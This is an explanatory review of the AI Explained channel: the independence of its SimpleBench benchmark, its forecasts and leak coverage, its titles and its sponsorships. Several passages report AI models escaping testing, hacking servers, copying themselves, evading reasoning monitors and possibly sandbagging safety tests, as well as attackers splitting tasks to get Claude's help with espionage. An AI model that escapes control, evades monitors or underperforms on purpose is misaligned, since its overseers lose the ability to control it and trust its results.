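SimpleBench scores also appear on other websites, but this doesn't mean they have been independently verified. Epoch AI says it takes its SimpleBench results directly from the official site, so its listing shows interest in the test but doesn't add a second measurement. New results appear on the benchmark page of LM Council, Philip's app for comparing models, before they reach the test's own website. Philip explained in the Signal to Noise issue *Kimi K2-Thinking Simple Bench + AI Explained app* that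 Epoch AI or Scale AI had supplied or checked nearly all the other scores on that page, but that the SimpleBench scores were "from me". He deserves credit for saying so, but a reader who sees the same score in all three places may be looking at one set of runs.

An outside group could fix much of this without publishing anything. Philip could share the private questions under a confidentiality agreement, and the group could rerun a few models, check for faulty answers and recruit a hundred people for a better human baseline.

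Kirgis uses SimpleBench with about the right amount of caution. He calls most benchmarks "basically garbage", but cites SimpleBench as part of his evidence that AI made important progress between 2024 and March 2026. He treats it as a sign of "situational awareness", which is slightly different from what the SimpleBench team say they are testing. He also warns readers to treat all such results with some scepticism, because developers can optimise models for a test in ways that don't carry over to other tasks. Keeping the other questions secret only partly prevents this, since a company that wanted a higher score could study the ten public questions and write thousands more like them.

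## Does the channel speculate too much or slant its framing?

Philip speculates fairly often, but he usually says when he is doing it, and his guesses have held up better than some of his titles. It would matter if he relied on leaks and executives' hints, predicted more than the evidence allows, chose titles that claim more than his videos do, or let sponsors affect his coverage, but no named researcher or commentator seems to have published any of these complaints about AI Explained. The best way to test them is to check his own episodes, since many are old enough to compare with what happened next.

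### Leaks and hints

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had warned the board about a powerful discovery, and the rumoured system became known as Q\*. In *Q\* - Clues to the Puzzle?* (2023), Philip theorised that OpenAI was letting a model produce many solutions to each problem, which takes more computing power at the moment of answering, and using a second model to check every step of the reasoning. He inferred this mainly from overlaps between the people in the leaks and those who wrote OpenAI's papers. A senior researcher at a leading lab told him the idea "had real legs", but he didn't name the researcher, so viewers couldn't weigh that endorsement.

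About half of the theory turned out to be right. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which does better because it spends more computation on its answers. The step-by-step checker looks less important, since the Chinese company DeepSeek built a comparable model, R1, without one. In January 2025 Philip titled a chapter of his episode on R1 "No More Process Rewarding?"

In 2023 Philip warned viewers that he might be "completely wrong" and that his theory couldn't explain the name Q\*. But he was careless with a thought experiment from Noam Brown of OpenAI, who had invited people to imagine spending $1 million on running a model to see what a future model might do. Philip asked whether OpenAI had done this, and a few minutes later wondered about "the million dollar inference run that spooked the researchers", though there was no evidence that such a run had happened.

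In the follow-up, *OpenAI Insights, Gemini News & Training Data Shenanigans* (2023), Philip read too much into Altman's refusal to comment on "that unfortunate leak". He reasonably took the remark to confirm that there had been a leak, but added that it seemed to imply researchers were worried about the safety of their breakthroughs. That doesn't follow, because a leak can be real even if some of the reported details are false. In the same video he repeated a report in The Information that Google had delayed its Gemini model to January. Google announced Gemini three days later, although the largest version didn't arrive until February.

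Philip's own advice on leaks is sensible. In late 2024 he told readers of Signal to Noise not to "get whiplash" from following leaks too closely, and to weigh companies' statements against the models they release. When OpenAI's finance chief said that its internal models would "blow your mind", he recommended "a gallon of salt". He also admitted that o1-preview had surprised him, which showed that progress can happen without leaks.

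He doesn't always follow this advice. In *AI CEO* (2025), he said he had received "juicy hints" about how OpenAI's unreleased o3 would do on SimpleBench, and that the score would be "competitive". He candidly called this an "egregious hint that I'm not backing up", but viewers had no way to check it. A March 2026 episode based on a leak worked out better. Philip reported that Anthropic expected an upcoming model to give governments a sense of urgency. Thirteen days later he covered Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from general release.

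### The GPT-5 leak

The episode "Leak: 'GPT-5 exhibits diminishing returns', Sam Altman: 'lol'", which Audible dates to 10 November 2024, covered a report in The Information that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

The episode, *Leak*, is one of Philip's more careful pieces. He showed how someone could make a gloomy video from the report or an excited one from Altman's recent interviews, in which Altman had hinted that AI might solve all of physics. He also told viewers that Brown had complained of being quoted selectively after The Information quoted him on the cost of larger models. Philip thought progress could continue even if building bigger models brought smaller gains, because a model that generates thousands of answers has more chances to find the right one, and even a slightly better model is better at recognising it.

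From this he predicted that if models like o1 could pick out the few useful reasoning steps in their training data, viewers should "expect rapid progress" on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of exceptionally hard maths problems. The best models then solved 1 or 2 per cent of them. Less than three months later, the FrontierMath score of OpenAI's o3-mini made him "double-take". In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on Tier 4, the hardest part of the test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Philip was right about the progress, though he had given no figure or deadline, and the result doesn't prove his explanation.

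The leak was largely right too. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the writer Cal Newport describes how companies saw diminishing returns from larger models and turned to further training on particular kinds of task. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Philip titled his review "GPT 4.5 - not so much wow".

The episode's title was its weakest part. Philip never reads out the phrase quoted in the title, and he says in the episode that Orion was the more favoured name. GPT-5 came out nine months later and was a different model, so anyone who saw only the title would have learned something false about GPT-5.

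### A forecast about AI that hacks

*AI 2027*, by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors, describes a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent in 2027. Philip was "not particularly convinced" when he reviewed it in *AI CEO*. He argued that companies wouldn't share the private code and data such a system would need, and that success on tidy benchmarks wouldn't carry over to messy work. He also thought a lab with limited computing power would let its best researchers choose the experiments until a model made consistently better choices. He expected much of the scenario to happen eventually, but over a decade instead of a couple of years.

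Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that by early 2027 a model could plan and carry out an escape by hacking into AI servers, installing copies of itself and evading detection. Philip predicted that even by 2030 no model would do this fully autonomously with 95 or 99 per cent reliability. He said he would admit he was wrong if models could do it by February 2027.

Philip's forecast applied a stricter standard than the scenario did. As he told his viewers, Kokotajlo and his co-authors had called the model's effectiveness at escaping "unknown and in doubt", so a model that escaped one time in three would be consistent with both their scenario and his forecast.

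Later events have made his forecast look much weaker. In July 2026, the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from internal testing and carried out the attack, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. In September, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Philip's own episode on Astra covered a test on a simulated copy of OpenAI's systems, in which Astra started up a model on unmonitored machines and evaded detection. This description comes from an automatic summary, Summify's *GPT 6 Astra, so good even OpenAI are worried*, so the details may be inexact.

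None of this quite meets his conditions. Hugging Face noticed the attack, and a success in a simulation doesn't establish 95 per cent reliability outside it. According to Summify's summary, Astra also evaded OpenAI's monitors of its written reasoning less than 11 per cent of the time. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told PBS that the popular account of machines going rogue at Hugging Face was the wrong story. The forecast therefore still holds in December 2026, but it will probably prove wrong before 2030.

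A looser guess in the same episode has done better. Philip said he could imagine models "maxing out" SimpleBench by June 2027, and by September 2026 the record score had passed his human baseline.

Philip was also a little grudging about Kokotajlo's record. He praised the "amazing predictions" Kokotajlo made in 2021 but noted that they weren't very wide-ranging. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) reviews the same predictions and calls them "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo was still making the case for the scenario in an interview with Rodriguez in September 2025, but neither he nor his co-authors seem to have replied to Philip.

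### Apple's paper

In June 2025 a post saying that AI models "don't actually reason at all" got more than 13 million views. It was about a paper in which Apple researchers gave models puzzles of increasing size, such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well on small puzzles but failed completely on large ones.

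Philip responded to the paper in *Apple's 'AI Can't Reason' Claim Seen By 13M+* (2025). His best argument was that small errors accumulate. A tower of *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs take 1,023. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time would solve the whole puzzle only about 36 per cent of the time. With 15 discs, which take 32,767 moves, it would almost never succeed. Accuracy can therefore collapse even if the model reasons in the same way throughout. Philip added that models normally have access to tools, and showed Claude failing at a long multiplication and then getting it right when it could write code.

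He was less convincing about why the models stopped early. He thought they had recognised that a full answer wouldn't fit within their output limit, which was 128,000 tokens (short pieces of text) for the Claude model. That may be true of the longest puzzles, but *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* (Dubach, 2025) points to Apple's finding that models reduced their effort while they still had room to continue. Models given the solution method still failed at the same level of difficulty.

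Parts of the episode are slanted, although Philip told viewers that he wasn't "trying to sell a narrative". He mentioned the cynical view that Apple produces more papers debunking AI than improving it, then said he would set it aside. He suspected Apple's researchers of having a "preconceived notion" about the models, because they had dropped a mathematics test that didn't show what they expected. Responding to a Guardian article by the AI critic Gary Marcus, he claimed that not "a single serious AI researcher" would have been surprised by the results, but he hadn't surveyed researchers and had just spent several minutes criticising Apple's researchers for being surprised. Marcus doesn't appear to have responded.

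The title is also misleading. The viral post's message was "AI can't reason", but Apple's researchers had written, more cautiously, that models "may be encountering fundamental barriers" to general reasoning.

### Are the titles stronger than the videos?

The channel's framing is sometimes slanted. The worst case is probably the title of a November 2025 episode on GPT-5.1, which adds that "Models Can Auto-Hack Govts". This referred to an espionage campaign, uncovered by Anthropic, in which attackers used Claude against companies and government agencies. People chose the targets and tricked Claude into helping by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces. The episode has chapters on that trick and on the "Hallucinating Hacker", so viewers heard about the limits that the title leaves out. Seven months earlier, Philip had joked that if AI could really hack and copy itself, he would be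 writing headlines like "oh my god, it can hack everything".

Other strong titles are closer to the facts. "GPT 6 Astra, so good even OpenAI are worried" is fair if Summify's summary is accurate, since it reports that OpenAI researchers worried that Astra could hide its reasoning and deliberately underperform on safety tests. An earlier 2026 title began with Altman's forecast of "AGI in 2026". Executives were talking this way. Fortune (2026) reported Altman saying in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Axios reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in September that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Still, putting an executive's boast in a title spreads it to many people who will never hear Philip's analysis.

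Many of Philip's titles play stories down, such as "o3 and o4-mini - they're great, but easy to over-hype" and "How Not to Read a Headline on AI". Rivals' titles can be much more sensational. One video about Q\*, listed by Video Highlight, was titled "The Leaked AGI BREAKTHROUGH That Almost Killed OpenAI", while Philip titled his "Clues to the Puzzle?"

### Does he correct himself?

Philip revisits his earlier judgements in passing, and doesn't seem to keep a public list of corrections. In December 2023 he told viewers that he had noticed months earlier that ChatGPT produced strange text when asked to repeat a letter many times, but had decided it wasn't worth a full video. Researchers then showed that some of this text came from the model's training data and included people's contact details, and he acknowledged that he had missed this. Summify's summaries of his 2026 episodes on Astra and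 the Hugging Face attack don't mention his forecast about hacking, though a summary could easily omit such an aside.

### Sponsors and his own products

Philip has several commercial interests, and he discloses them more consistently in his videos than in the written notes.

| Interest | How viewers learn of it |
|---|---|
| AssemblyAI, speech-to-text software | Philip named it as a sponsor aloud in 2023 and 2024; many later notes have only a link |
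| Weights & Biases, developer tools | In April 2025 he said it sponsored the video "and indeed the entire benchmark"; the link in the notes contains the word "sponsorship" |
| Storyblocks, stock footage | He thanks it as a sponsor in both the Apple episode and its notes |
| 80,000 Hours, careers charity | The notes have a dedicated link, usually without a label and once marked "Job Board" |
| Epoch AI, research group | Summify names it as the sponsor of one episode; notes from February 2026 have a dedicated link |
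| AI Insiders and LM Council | He promotes both as his own, with a price or discount code |

Philip calls AssemblyAI a sponsor in the GPT-5 leak episode, but the episode's notes don't, so a bare link in the notes doesn't prove that he hid a sponsorship. Someone who reads only the notes still often can't tell an advertisement from a source, which a one-word label beside each link would fix.

That episode also has the clearest example of a sponsor's product appearing among the news. Near the end, Philip moved from progress in video and speech to AssemblyAI's new Universal-2 system, which he said made far fewer errors than its competitors. The notes list it beside news of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. He said that AssemblyAI was a sponsor and that he had approached the company himself. Even so, he probably would not have included a speech-to-text update without the sponsorship.

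There is no similar evidence that a sponsor changed his judgement of a leading AI model, and none of the sponsors in the table sells one. When he recommended a free chatbot in June 2025, he chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and said that its top score on SimpleBench had influenced him slightly. He also did not adopt his advertisers' views. 80,000 Hours made a video, *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*, urging people to take seriously the scenario that Philip had doubted. Links to 80,000 Hours have continued to appear in his notes.

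Epoch AI has sponsored Philip, lists SimpleBench on its website, and created FrontierMath, which he has often covered. Nothing suggests that either side did the other a favour, but these ties mean the listing isn't a fully independent endorsement of SimpleBench.

Philip also depends on AI companies for early access to their models. He had Claude 4 before its release in May 2025, and said so in the first line of his notes. Early access lets him test a model in time for launch day, but it also gives him a reason to stay on good terms with its maker. His launch-day episode on Claude 4 still opened with three controversies about the release.
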